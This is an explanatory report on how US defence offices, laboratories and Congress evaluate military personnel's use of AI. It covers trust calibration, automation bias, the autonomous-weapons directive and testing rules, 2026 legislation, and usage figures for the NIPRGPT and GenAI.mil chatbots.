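# Who Evaluates How Military Personnel Work with AI: Research, Testing and Ethics Offices

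## What is being evaluated, and which offices are involved

Armed forces use artificial intelligence to search imagery, identify possible targets, plan routes and draft documents. In much of this work, a person reads the system's output and decides what to do with it. Evaluating how personnel work with AI means finding out whether they understand the system, trust it to the right degree and perform better with it than without it. In the United States, several offices of the Department of Defense (which has also called itself the Department of War since 2025) and laboratories in the armed services do this evaluation, while Congress and its auditors monitor it from outside.

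In 2024, the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) issued guidance on testing this human side, the *Human Systems Integration Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Capabilities Framework*. One example concerns a classifier, a model that labels vehicles. The classifier always returns its best guess, but its operator believes it can also answer "I don't know". When the classifier labels a school bus a troop carrier, the operator accepts the label.

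A classifier picks from a list of labels that its developers fixed in advance. If the list has no entry for school buses, every label it can give a school bus is wrong, and it picks the closest military vehicle. The label "troop carrier" then means only that a troop carrier is the nearest match on the list, but the operator assumes that the vehicle is one and that the system would have flagged any uncertainty.

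Now suppose that testers examine the classifier alone. They run it on a set of images and count the correct labels, which is how *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), the Department of Defense's rulebook for operational tests of AI, defines a model's accuracy. If 950 of 1,000 labels are right, the accuracy is 95%, regardless of how well the operator understands the system. Adding school buses to the images would help somewhat, but the testers would record each mislabelled bus as another classifier error. The results would not show the operator's false belief, because the testers did not question the operator.

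Giving the classifier an "unknown" output would be a good repair, and so would an on-screen notice that the system always guesses. But neither looks necessary until someone discovers that operators expect an "unknown", and that takes a test with an operator. The manual requires such tests. Operational testers must assess how well users can predict and interpret the system's actions, including when it goes outside its expected range, and whether users can recognise and react to unexpected behaviour.

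Singh (2025), a presentation on testing human-AI systems, held technical performance constant and changed the human role. One arrangement passed cases below a fixed confidence threshold to a human expert. In another, the threshold fell with each correct AI decision, to imitate growing trust, and rose by 20% after an encounter with an improvised bomb, to imitate betrayal. The results changed significantly. These rules simplify human reactions, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about real soldiers, but the comparison still shows that a model's score does not determine the score of the model and its user together.

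### The vocabulary

Human systems integration is the set of design, development and support practices that let people use a technology effectively, efficiently and safely. It covers displays, manuals and training as well as the machine, and it is much older than AI. The National Academies' *Definitions and Perspectives* (2023), a chapter of a study of AI testing in the US Air Force, traces the service's close attention to the subject to the Vietnam War, when poor cockpit design limited performance.

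Human-machine teaming is a special case of human systems integration in which the person and the machine pursue the same goal, both affect the situation, and coordinate their actions. An uncrewed aircraft that changes position as the pilot beside it manoeuvres would meet all three conditions, but a program that counts vehicles in last week's photographs probably would not. The psychologist Nancy Cooke advised the National Academies committee to think of AI as "a teammate of a different species", and compared the relationship to the one people have with their pets. The committee observed that the department had so far concentrated on AI that augments people rather than AI that might act as a teammate. Much military work with AI therefore needs human systems integration but does not meet the three conditions for teaming.

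Trust is a user's belief that a system is dependable, and reliance is the act of depending on it. Users often have one without the other. A soldier under orders to use a system may rely on it without trusting it, and an analyst who trusts a system may be too busy to use it. Trust is calibrated when it leads a user to rely on the system only where the system performs well. The operator in the school bus example might have reasonable trust in the classifier for vehicles on its list and far too much for everything else, and a questionnaire with one overall trust rating would not show the difference. The National Academies committee disliked the word "trust" because people tend to treat it as a yes-or-no matter. It preferred to ask how users gain "justified confidence" over time, which depends on the task, the system's record and the user's familiarity with the system.

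Automation bias usually means the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. An operator who saw children boarding the bus but still reported a troop carrier would be showing this bias. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) defines it more broadly in its glossary, as a tendency to consistently overestimate or underestimate the dependability of automated systems. That definition covers both following a bad system and ignoring a good one. The narrower meaning is more useful because the two errors need opposite remedies.

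Developmental testing takes place during design and development, to find faults and check that a system meets its specifications. Operational testing puts the system in front of representative users, with realistic missions and adversaries, to judge whether it works in practice. For aircraft, the two have traditionally been separate phases. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), another chapter of the Air Force study, describes how an aircraft that fails developmental testing goes back to the engineers, while one that passes moves on to operational testing and returns to the developmental testers if it fails there. The committee concluded that this clean division doesn't work for AI. A deployed model will certainly meet conditions that were absent from its training data, and its developers will retrain it, creating a new version that needs another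 evaluation.

### Four questions that sound alike

Whether a military AI system "works" can mean several things, and evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for another.

*Does the model work?* This technical question is hard to answer for machine learning. Aircraft testers know that performance can change abruptly near the speed of sound, but for most machine learning, according to the Department of Defense's guidebook, no physical or empirical theory predicts where such changes will occur. A small change in the input can produce a sharply different output, and the conditions in which the model performs poorly may be scattered throughout its range of use, not just at the edges. Testers therefore need to measure worst-case performance separately from average performance and describe those conditions concisely to operators.

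Some evaluations test the person and the machine together to find out whether people can use the system well. The National Academies committee suggested, as a basic measure of success, that the combination should do better than the human alone, the AI alone or the previous version of the combination. These comparisons can give different results. Suppose an analyst identifies 80% of vehicles correctly, a model identifies 90%, and the two together identify 85%. The pair does better than the analyst alone but worse than the model alone, so testers who compared it only with the analyst would record a success. The committee acknowledged that such measures are hard to construct, partly because early AI models often perform worse than the non-AI systems they are supposed to replace. It also found that the Air Force had no standard, repeatable process for producing them. The CDAO's 2024 guidance,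 which sets out 13 concepts for testers to consider, is one attempt to provide some structure.

Of the four questions, whether people use the tools is the easiest to measure. The CDAO reports that GenAI.mil, the department's site for generative AI tools, reached 1 million unique active users in 2026, who had entered nearly 40 million prompts, or about 40 each. These figures are good evidence of uptake, but they don't show whether users noticed the wrong answers. The standard rules for operational tests don't fill that gap, because the 2024 manual excludes generative AI until test procedures for it mature.

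Uptake and good use can also conflict, because calibrated trust sometimes requires people to rely on a system less. The CDAO's statement that "technology is useless without trust" is fair if the worry is that nobody will use a good system. But a better training course might well lower operators' trust in the classifier by teaching them about the school bus problem.

*Is the use lawful and ethical?* This question needs a separate answer because an accurate classifier with a skilled and willing operator can still be used in an unlawful attack. In 2020 the department adopted five ethical principles for AI, which say its systems should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Its programme for putting them into practice is called Responsible AI. Testers supply part of the evidence, but the guidebook places accountability for employing a system outside the testing function.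 Testers describe the risks so that leaders can decide whether to employ it.

The line is not perfectly sharp. The manual's definition of "traceable" requires relevant personnel to have an appropriate understanding of the technology. An operator who wrongly thinks that the classifier can answer "I don't know" lacks that understanding, so the same false belief is both a usability fault and a failure to meet an ethical principle. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, notes in its October 2026 report *Artificial Intelligence* that the department also expects the Responsible AI programme to build trust, overcome hesitancy and thereby speed adoption. The programme therefore has to encourage people to use AI and make sure that they use it properly. These aims are compatible, but a rise in the number of users is evidence only of progress on the first.

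### The offices

The service laboratories, such as the Air Force's 711th Human Performance Wing, research human performance, training and systems integration, and mainly address whether people can use a system well. The CDAO leads AI adoption and sets Responsible AI policy for the whole department, so it mainly asks whether people adopt AI and whether they use it lawfully and ethically. The developmental test office (the Office of the Director, Developmental Test, Evaluation, and Assessments, or DTE&A) mainly asks whether the technology works. DTE&A's *About the Office of Developmental Test, Evaluation and Assessment* describes the office's task as providing independent assessments of technical performance and maturity. The operational test office (the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation) oversees the services' tests under realistic conditions, which makes it the main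 official judge of whether representative users can accomplish a mission with the system. GAO and Congress use audits and legislation to check from outside whether the department is keeping its commitments on lawful and ethical use.

The laboratories, the CDAO and both test offices share responsibility for evaluating whether people can use a system well. The guidebook calls for developmental testers to examine human systems integration, calibrated trust and human-machine teaming too. Its reason is that problems discovered late force costly rework of both the design and the plan for using it. Operational testers also have to evaluate systems against the five ethical principles.

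These bodies also answer to different people, though two of them share a superior. The CDAO, which is charged with speeding AI adoption, now sits under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. The developmental test office, which checks whether the technology is mature, sits under the same official, according to *Christopher C. Collins*, the Department of War's official biography of the office's executive director. Federal law also puts this Under Secretary in charge of supervising developmental testing across the department, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), which prepares briefings for Congress.

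The operational test office, DOT&E, reports separately to the department's leadership. Amy Henninger, its director since March 2026, is a Senate-confirmed presidential appointee. Her official biography, DOT&E's *The Honorable Amy E. Henninger, Ph.D*, describes her as the Secretary of Defense's senior adviser on operational testing. GAO is outside the department, and members of Congress can have it start a review without passing a law. Its October 2026 audit began with a provision in a Senate report on the annual defence bill for GAO to review how the department was implementing and overseeing its Responsible AI guidance.

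## What law and policy require

Three Department of Defense orders require a programme to evaluate its users as well as its machine. Directive 3000.09 covers autonomy in weapons, Instruction 5000.95 covers human systems integration in acquisition, and Manual 5000.101 covers operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. All three bind department officials, but the department's leaders can rewrite them, whereas only Congress can amend a statute. Guidance is weaker still, because a programme manager is free to ignore it. The CDAO's 2024 framework, the source of the school bus example, deals most directly with the operator's false belief, but it is guidance and says it does not provide "binding policy and requirements".

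### The weapons directive

The most detailed duties are in the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks approved in January 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention. A semi-autonomous system may find, identify and prioritise possible targets for an operator, but it engages only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that the operator has selected. The directive covers both kinds, so the school bus classifier would come under it if it were part of a weapon system, even if a person chose every target.

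Both kinds of weapon need an interface that is "readily understandable to trained operators", gives clear feedback on the system's status, and has clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The interface might show which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will. The armed services must certify that operators are trained in what the system can do. They must also review that training periodically, so that operators and commanders understand the system's limits in realistic conditions, including when an adversary interferes.

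The directive's testing rules cover users partly through its definition of "failure", which lists human error and faulty human-machine interaction among the causes. Realistic tests have to show that a weapon is robust enough to minimise failures, so a programme that tested only the machine would leave those two causes unexamined.

None of these duties specifies a passing threshold. "Readily understandable" could mean that nine in ten operators can predict when the system will fire, or only that a few operators said they liked the screen. The central standard, that weapons must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", is equally imprecise. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, the US mission to the United Nations described the phrase in 2016 as deliberately vague, because the right level changes with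 the environment. That is a fair reason not to set one level for every weapon, but the vagueness also means that each programme largely decides for itself how much evidence about its operators is enough.

Unless they are exempt, autonomous weapons need further approval both before formal development and before fielding. Before development, the Under Secretary for Policy, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve the weapon, based on its design and the plans for testing. Before fielding, the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment replaces the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering as an approver. The three officials must then verify that tests or other demonstrations have shown that the interface, doctrine and training allow operators to exercise appropriate judgment. The operational test office and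 the CDAO do not approve the weapon at either stage, but both belong to the working group that supports the review.

Many weapons that use AI never go through this review. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, and so are some supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles by attacking incoming materiel rather than people. Whether a weapon is exempt can depend more on how the military intends to use it than on how it is engineered. Just Security gives the example of Anduril's Altius drones, which can carry out a whole mission alone. In a 2023 interview, the company's chief executive said an operator still makes the final decision to attack. If the military intends to use the drone only in that way, it counts as semi-autonomous and needs no senior review. Commanders may not later use it as an autonomous weapon without approval.

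The boundary can also move during a mission. In another of the article's examples, a commander sends a drone swarm against a formation of enemy tanks that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered. The commander selected a specific group, but it is unclear whether the drones may now hunt for its members one by one. Evaluators who test operators only against a stationary formation would not learn whether the operators understand what the swarm would do if the tanks scattered.

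In cases of urgent military need, any of the four officials involved in the two approvals may ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the review. A waiver removes the need for the senior approvals and the rules for the review itself, but not the separate requirements for interfaces, training and testing. A weapon fielded under a waiver would still need trained operators and a usable interface, but the senior officials would not have to check the evidence for them first.

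Congress has since addressed notification of these waivers in Section 1061 of the fiscal 2026 defence authorization act, which AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* summarises. Through notification, lawmakers learn that a weapon has been exempted from the review, but they don't get a veto. The section also adds provisions on legal reviews to an earlier law on lethal autonomous weapons.

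The public sees much less of these reviews. Human Rights Watch (2023) urged the department to limit waivers and make its reviews transparent, and noted that the directive does not apply to the Central Intelligence Agency, which has used armed drones. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that a Pentagon spokesperson declined to discuss the review of any particular weapon. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether poor evidence about operators has ever delayed or stopped a weapon.

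A fielded weapon needs a new senior review if updates change its algorithms, missions or targets so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it. For smaller changes, the directive's checks focus on whether critical safety features still work and how the system behaves in any new operating state. A retrained classifier could pass those checks even if its errors had shifted to a type of vehicle that operators had learned to trust it to identify. The periodic review of operators' training might catch this, but the directive sets no interval for that review and does not tie it to model updates.

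A replacement for the 2023 directive is overdue. President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, gave the department 90 days to update it and ordered annual reviews after that. The deadline fell in early September, but the department does not appear to have published a new version by early December. A new version might not change the duties on user evaluation much. Breaking Defense reported that the 2023 revision grew from 15 pages to 24 without imposing major new limits on the development of autonomous weapons. The White House asked for an update that respects the chain of command and speeds AI adoption, and did not mention evidence about operators. Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, note that the memorandum makes the military chain of command, not external regulators, accountable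 for AI use.

### The acquisition and testing rules

Instruction 5000.95, issued in 2022, applies to defence acquisition programmes in general, so it covers a much wider range of equipment than the weapons directive, but it is less specific about what a programme has to prove. *Human Systems Integration (HSI)*, a reference page from the Pentagon's acquisition university (DAU), quotes the instruction's main requirement that the programme manager plan for and implement human systems integration from early in acquisition and throughout the product's life. The work spans seven domains, including human factors engineering, training and safety. The manager must also keep the service's human systems integration staff involved in the teams that develop and review programme documents.

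The goal is to optimise total system performance and total ownership cost, while making sure that users can complete their mission. Specialists can cite cost to argue for early testing, but a manager who is short of money can also cite it to argue for a smaller user study. The instruction requires attention to users, but the quoted duty doesn't specify an experiment, a sample size or a minimum level of user performance.

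A companion instruction on engineering, 5000.88, comes closer to requiring an evaluation. Slides from the Department of Defense (2023) quote its call for "frequent and iterative end user validation" of features and usability under defined operational conditions. Programmes must also write a systems engineering plan that covers specialist subjects and other design considerations, but the official who approves the plan may waive required elements. The programme manager's duties under 5000.95 would still apply, but a waiver may remove the part of the plan that would have shown a reviewer that nobody intended to test the users.

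Policy and statute above these instructions set similar requirements, but in general terms. The Department of War quotes its overall acquisition directive, 5000.01, as saying that human systems integration planning will begin early in a programme's life. Slides from NDIA, a defence industry association, quote section 902 of Public Law 116-92, the fiscal 2020 defence authorization act, which requires the Secretary of Defense to coordinate and manage human systems integration across acquisition programmes. That duty falls on the department as a whole, so a programme could run a poor user test, or none, without obviously putting the Secretary in breach.

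Manual 5000.101, from December 2024, is the most specific of the three orders about what testers must find out. One of its checks is whether users can predict a system's actions. The school bus operator would fail that check if testers asked what the classifier does with a vehicle that isn't on its list.

The manual's influence depends heavily on who approves the test plan. For autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, the weapons directive requires the head of the operational test office to review and approve operational test plans for major acquisition programmes and others designated for the office's oversight. The office can therefore send back a plan without realistic users. Smaller programmes outside that oversight do not need this approval. The Department of Defense still requires developmental and operational tests of every weapon the directive covers, whatever its acquisition route,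 but tests of these smaller programmes may get less independent scrutiny. The choice of which programmes to oversee may therefore affect the manual's influence as much as any formal waiver.

### What Congress proposed in 2026

The department's leaders can drop a rule in a directive when they no longer want it. In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the fiscal 2027 defence authorization bill that would have put much of the weapons directive into law. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes a framework that would keep the "appropriate levels of human judgment" standard and the senior review. It would also require that commanders and operators be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human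 responsibility’*, credit a provision to Senator Mark Kelly. According to Liang, most of the wording came from a bill by Senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons that the committee's Republican majority accepted, with substantial parts of Kelly's own bill added.

The framework was an attempt to specify what "human judgment" requires. Systems would have to allow human supervision, include ways to intervene or end an attack, and have fail-safe mechanisms for manual control. They would also have to send adequate monitoring data to their controllers and keep records of how they selected targets. Most of these are features of the machine, so an inspector could check them without involving an operator. Such an inspection could miss problems that arise in use, such as an operator having too little time to press a working abort button.

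Under the draft, a repository would also track failures, unintended behaviour and near misses in actual use. Near misses are especially useful for studying people because they include cases in which an operator caught the machine's error, which accident counts leave out. The bill would also set criteria for verification and testing, and make the operational test office responsible for ensuring that systems work as expected against adversaries who adapt. The Pentagon's budget request for the same year would have cut that office's funding by two-thirds, so the office might have struggled to do the extra work.

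The draft also included a proposal by Kelly and Senator Tom Cotton for the Pentagon to assess how AI use affects "the maintenance and retention of essential warfighter skills". Of the parts of the draft that Liang describes, this comes closest to ordering a study of the users themselves. It concerns the skills people may lose when AI does their work rather than how well they perform with AI, though the same experiments could address both.

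The committee urged the department to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and AI, and largely supported the expansion of generative AI and software agents. Its only categorical ban was on using autonomy or AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. In its version, the House committee told the department to update its directive and consider many of the same issues, but left it to work out the details.

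On 8 December 2026, the committee's leaders released a negotiated text. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) describes it as the product of the bill the committee reported on 16 June and the one the House passed on 22 July. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* lists these earlier versions as S. 4784 and H.R. 8800. The negotiated text was still a bill on 9 December, when *US-Israel integration measures dropped from defense bill, sources say* (Zengerle, 2026) reported that it no longer included provisions to integrate the US and Israeli militaries more closely. Other provisions in the earlier versions may also not have survived the negotiations.

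The negotiated bill, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), covers research and testing in Title II, where several sections affect the testing offices. Section 212 concerns the deputy directors of the operational test office and the availability of its annual reports, and section 218 concerns an alternative testing route for designated acquisition programmes. Section 234 sets up a pilot on data security for AI systems. Section 217 includes a test and evaluation repository, but its heading does not mention incidents or near misses.

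No section heading in Title II mentions human-machine teaming, human systems integration or the Senate committee's framework for autonomous weapons. This is weak evidence that Congress dropped the framework, since it could be in another title. For example, Congress put the 2026 provision on waivers in that year's general provisions, not with research and testing. The headings are slightly stronger evidence that Congress did not create a research duty on teaming, since such a duty would most naturally go in Title II.

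### Tools outside the weapons and testing rules

Very different rules can apply to the same classifier depending on where the military installs it. The weapons directive excludes unarmed platforms, cyberspace capabilities and anything that is not a weapon system. The testing manual currently excludes generative AI.

| Tool | Weapons directive (3000.09) | Operational testing manual (5000.101) |
| --- | --- | --- |
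| Classifier that cues targets in a weapon system | Applies, usually without senior review if an operator selects each target | Applies |
| The same classifier on an unarmed reconnaissance drone | Does not apply | Applies |
| Planning software outside a weapon system | Does not apply | Applies unless the software uses generative AI |
| Office assistant built on generative AI | Does not apply | Does not apply for now |

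An operator of the reconnaissance drone could make the school bus mistake and send the mistaken report to a unit that then fires. The error would affect the attack as much as one made by a classifier inside the weapon, but the directive's rules on interfaces and operator training would not cover the drone operator.

Planning software is harder to classify, because some of it now gets close to the decision to attack. An article in Just Security discusses AI agents that would combine incoming data and propose courses of action to a commander, and says it is unclear where they fall in the Pentagon's definitions. A commander who picks from three proposed attacks is making a human decision, but the software has already discarded other options. The directive's definitions cover how a weapon selects and engages its targets, so they don't offer an obvious way to assess how well the commander understands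 what the software left out.

Office tools are further from the battlefield, but their users can still make serious mistakes. In October 2026, the Pentagon announced a pilot that will use AI to manage the classification and handling of sensitive military information (Lawrence, 2026, *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*). If such a tool suggested too low a classification for a document and a busy official accepted it, this would be automation bias with real consequences, but the weapons directive does not cover it.

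Instruction 5000.95 still applies when the department buys such tools through an acquisition programme, and it is probably the best existing basis for requiring a user evaluation. But it fits commercial AI awkwardly. Under the instruction, a manager should consider users early in design, but a commercial chatbot arrives largely finished, and its supplier may change the model later. More tools are likely to arrive this way, since the White House has told agencies to make advanced models broadly available "without delay" and to update procurement processes so they can bring in new models quickly.

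The June memorandum could fill part of the gap. It ordered a policy on the governance of AI in national security systems within 90 days, and standard methods for testing AI within 120 days. The testing is meant to assure confidentiality, integrity, reliability, availability and interoperability, but a system could have all these qualities while its users misunderstood its output. The memorandum also ordered a curriculum, within 120 days, to train relevant personnel to use AI and keep up with its capabilities and limitations. It did not order anyone to check whether trained personnel then use the tools well.

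## The bodies that study how personnel adopt and use AI

If anyone checks whether trained personnel use AI tools well, it will probably be researchers rather than the officials who buy the tools. The armed services have laboratories that study human performance, and the Pentagon also pays outside centres for research. Testers examine a particular system that the military may soon field, while researchers usually study more general questions, such as when operators stop checking a machine's answers. Their studies may use a simulation or even a video game. Researchers normally have no formal say in whether the military fields a system.

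Most of these bodies have kept their names since 2025, but many of their staff have left. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a 90-day review of the department's almost 90 research laboratories and centres. According to DefenseScoop's *Data-backed review exposes urgent friction points threatening U.S. defense research enterprise*, the evidence did not support closing or merging them, but the main military laboratories had lost about 14% of their workforce, partly because of a hiring freeze, a lapse in federal funding and a deferred resignation programme. The reviewers called much of the loss "indiscriminate", because laboratory directors had not shaped it. The figure is an average across all disciplines, so it doesn't measure the loss of psychologists or human factors specialists, who may work in teams so small that one resignation could end a line of work.

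### The service laboratories

The Air Force's main centre for this research is the 711th Human Performance Wing in Ohio, part of the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) under Air Force Materiel Command. Colonel Dale Harrell took command of the wing in March 2026 (Clouse, 2026, *AFRL’s 711th Human Performance Wing welcomes new commander*). The wing's recent projects include the DASH series of experiments, which explored how AI can help operators make faster, better decisions in complex battles, according to Nellis Air Force Base.

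In April 2026, AFRL merged 11 organisations into seven. The wing remains, but its human effectiveness projects, the part most relevant to AI, now fall under a new Foundational Technology Directorate along with basic research and materials science. Accounts differ on how fully the projects have left the wing. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFRL Restructures amid Pentagon’s Innovation Reform Effort* describes them as "previously under" the wing, while the laboratory's *AFRL redesigns for strategic advantage* (2026) says that the new directorate "aligns" them with the other research and that the wing continues its existing missions. The laboratory also ruled out involuntary job cuts and site closures.

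The change may help researchers who study trust in machines work more closely with other basic scientists, but it may also move them further from the wing's trainers, who see how airmen actually behave. A spokesperson told Air & Space Forces Magazine that AFRL's two main measures of success are how long a technology takes to mature for operational use and how fast the laboratory delivers it to the offices that buy equipment. Finding that operators misread a display would probably make both figures worse in the short run, even if it prevented a serious mistake later.

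Funding is also likely to shrink. The administration's fiscal 2027 request would cut the Air Force's applied research by $338 million, or about a fifth, to $1.258 billion, according to the University of Washington's *More information on the administration budget request* (2026). Basic research would lose only $20 million, or about 5%. This difference may favour work on general questions about human behaviour over work that applies the answers to military equipment, though Congress decides the final amounts.

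The Army divides its human research among several laboratories. Chris Manning, who is in charge of the service's research and technology, told a Senate subcommittee in May 2026 that the Army has 12 main laboratories with about 19,000 civilians and 1,400 uniformed personnel. The laboratories answer to four different parts of the service, including its personnel staff, known as G-1, and its new Transformation and Training Command (Manning, 2026, *Reviewing Department of War Science and Technology Strategy, Policy, and Programs*).

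The Army Research Laboratory does the most fundamental work. Its eleven research areas include "Humans in Complex Systems", according to the U.S. Army's *Army research helps advance industry-developed hybrid microgrid during exercise in the Philippines*. The Tactical Behavior Research Laboratory, a smaller unit at Picatinny Arsenal in New Jersey, studies how soldiers perform with weapons while engineers can still change the design. DVIDS, the military's news service, reports that the unit combines performance data, soldiers' opinions and physiological measurements. That combination would suit evaluations of AI well, because a soldier may say that a targeting aid is easy to use while performing worse with it.

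The Army Research Institute for the Behavioral and Social Sciences studies soldiers more broadly. Its *Broad Agency Announcement for Basic Research (Fiscal Year 2026)* (2025) shows that it was still seeking new projects. In July 2025, it received an Army award for moving research into practice, according to the U.S. Army's *Army Research Institute wins achievement award for contribution to Army’s recruiting transformation*. The award was for work on recruiting, which is not closely related to human-AI teaming. Because the institute works for the personnel staff and recruiting is a personnel matter, the sponsor of the research was close to the people who could use it. A laboratory that studies how operators read a targeting display rarely has that advantage, because a different organisation buys the display.

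### The Navy, DARPA and the outside centres

The Office of Naval Research mainly funds outside scientists for the Navy and Marine Corps. One of its programme officers, Marc Steinberg, helped the company Sonalysts think through how to study teams of people and AI. The resulting paper, *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams* (Asiala, McCarthy and Huang, 2023), compares the simulated tasks that researchers use for such studies. Sonalysts made the comparison as part of an internal initiative to prepare for its own research, so it is more useful to researchers than to a programme manager buying a system.

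DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, has studied human-AI teaming more directly. In its ASIST programme (Artificial Social Intelligence for Successful Teams), people searched for and rescued victims in a version of the video game Minecraft while AI agents tried to understand the team and advise it. Asiala and colleagues assessed two of the programme's game environments for reuse by other researchers.

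DARPA has kept its name, but it now sits alongside the CDAO, the office promoting AI adoption. Slides by Glassman (2026), a Pentagon science official, show both among six bodies under the department's chief technology officer, who is also the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. That officer can therefore connect a DARPA finding to the CDAO's tools, but also has a stake in the tools spreading quickly and so may be reluctant to hear unfavourable findings.

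Federally funded research and development centres are private organisations, often non-profit, that do long-term work for government sponsors. The Institute for Defense Analyses works mainly for the Secretary of Defense's offices, including the operational test office. RAND has separate centres for the Air Force, the Army and the Secretary's offices. The sponsor receives each report and decides what to do with it. The Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* notes that some members of Congress have questioned how well agencies oversee these centres and whether they have moved beyond their original missions.

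The Institute for Defense Analyses has studied its own staff's work with GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. Researchers timed data analysis tasks and compared the quality of the results. They also compared the model's summaries of the institute's publications with the existing ones to see how much a faster method might reduce quality. These tasks are far from combat, but the researchers measured speed and quality together, which the much larger military chatbot projects have mostly not done.

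### NIPRGPT and GenAI.mil

The Air Force launched its chatbot, NIPRGPT, in June 2024 and named it after NIPRNet, the military's unclassified network. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) ran the project with the Air Force's chief information officer and offered the tool to airmen, Space Force members, civilian employees and contractors. The aim was partly to give people an approved tool before they put sensitive information into public ones. AFRL's *Department of the Air Force launches NIPRGPT* suggests uses such as correspondence, background papers and code.

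Officials called NIPRGPT an experiment, and in some respects it was. The launch announcement listed metrics including computational efficiency, resource use and security compliance, and promised to collect feedback from users. After five months, AFRL's lead for AI, Amanda Bullock, told DefenseScoop that people mainly used it to summarise documents, draft them and get help with code (*How things are going with the Air Force’s experimental NIPRGPT chatbot*). Pilots were among those using it for code. She also said the department didn't have enough computing power.

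C4ISRNET's *Air Force’s ChatGPT-like AI pilot draws 80K users in initial months* (2024) reports that AFRL planned to use usage trends to learn which features people wanted and what those features might be worth to them. Usage counts are useful for deciding what to buy, since a feature that nobody uses is probably not worth buying.

But it can't establish whether the summaries were any good. Suppose an officer asks for a one-page summary of a 40-page safety report, and the chatbot leaves out the one condition under which the equipment is dangerous. The officer is pleased and uses the tool again. This looks like a success in the usage data, and the officer's feedback might be favourable too, because the officer has no reason to suspect an omission.

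AFRL could have run a better experiment fairly easily. It could have given some offices access to NIPRGPT a month before others, collected the same kind of document from both groups, and asked reviewers to grade the documents without knowing which group had written them. It had plenty of volunteers, and specialists in human performance worked in the same laboratory. The published results do not appear to include such a comparison.

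Individual accounts contain only hints about quality. One user, writing in Defense Acquisition Magazine (2025), described using NIPRGPT to generate code and task tickets, though a person still had to debug and refine the code. The user considered the experience invaluable, and may well have been right, but a fair estimate of the time saved would have to subtract the time spent on those corrections.

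The Army blocked NIPRGPT from its networks in April 2025 over cybersecurity and data governance concerns, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Shutting Down AI Chatbot NIPRGPT*. The Air Force then closed the service on 31 December 2025, earlier than planned, because the department had launched GenAI.mil on 9 December. Users had three weeks to move. DefenseScoop's *Air Force sunsetting NIPRGPT generative AI platform by Dec. 31* reports that they had no tool to export their work and would lose access to their chat histories. The Air Force had not clearly explained what would happen to the stored data. Researchers could have learned from those records what people asked, what the chatbot answered and perhaps whether users challenged the answers.

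An Air Force spokesperson said that usage data from NIPRGPT had informed the department's strategy for generative AI. GenAI.mil began with Google's Gemini, and the Pentagon has since added ChatGPT and Grok (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*). Usage tracking has continued on a larger scale, with recent figures in Rogelberg (2026), *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use*; Graham (2026), *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*; and Harper (2026), *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*.

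| Date | Number | People counted | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| September 2024 | 80,000 | Those who had tried NIPRGPT in its first three months | Air & Space Forces Magazine |
| December 2025 | 700,000 | Everyone who had used NIPRGPT | Air & Space Forces Magazine |
| December 2025 | 80,000 | Personnel using commercial AI tools | Rogelberg |
| June 2026 | 1.5 million | Personnel using commercial AI tools | Rogelberg |
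| September 2026 | Over 2 million | GenAI.mil users in one week | Graham |
| September 2026 | About 500,000 | GenAI.mil "power users" | Harper |

Use has risen, but the headline growth rate of 1,775% is misleading because it starts from the 80,000 people who were using commercial tools in December 2025, when about 700,000 had already used NIPRGPT. Many of the people counted as new users had probably worked with a military chatbot before. The weekly figure from September is better evidence of adoption because it excludes people who tried the service once in the spring and never returned. It shows that more than half of a workforce of 3 million to 3.5 million used GenAI.mil in a single week.

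There is much less evidence about performance. Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, said that AI could draft a report to Congress in five hours instead of 200. Jacob Glassman, who produced the slides on the department's research bodies, said that a short-staffed team had used GenAI.mil for such a report and told him it was "the best report we've written in the past five years". Rogelberg, who recounts both claims, reasonably concludes that the quality of the work remains unproven. The team was judging its own report and knew it had used AI. Michael's figure is more specific, but it covers one favourable kind of task, and a draft produced in five hours may still need many hours of checking.

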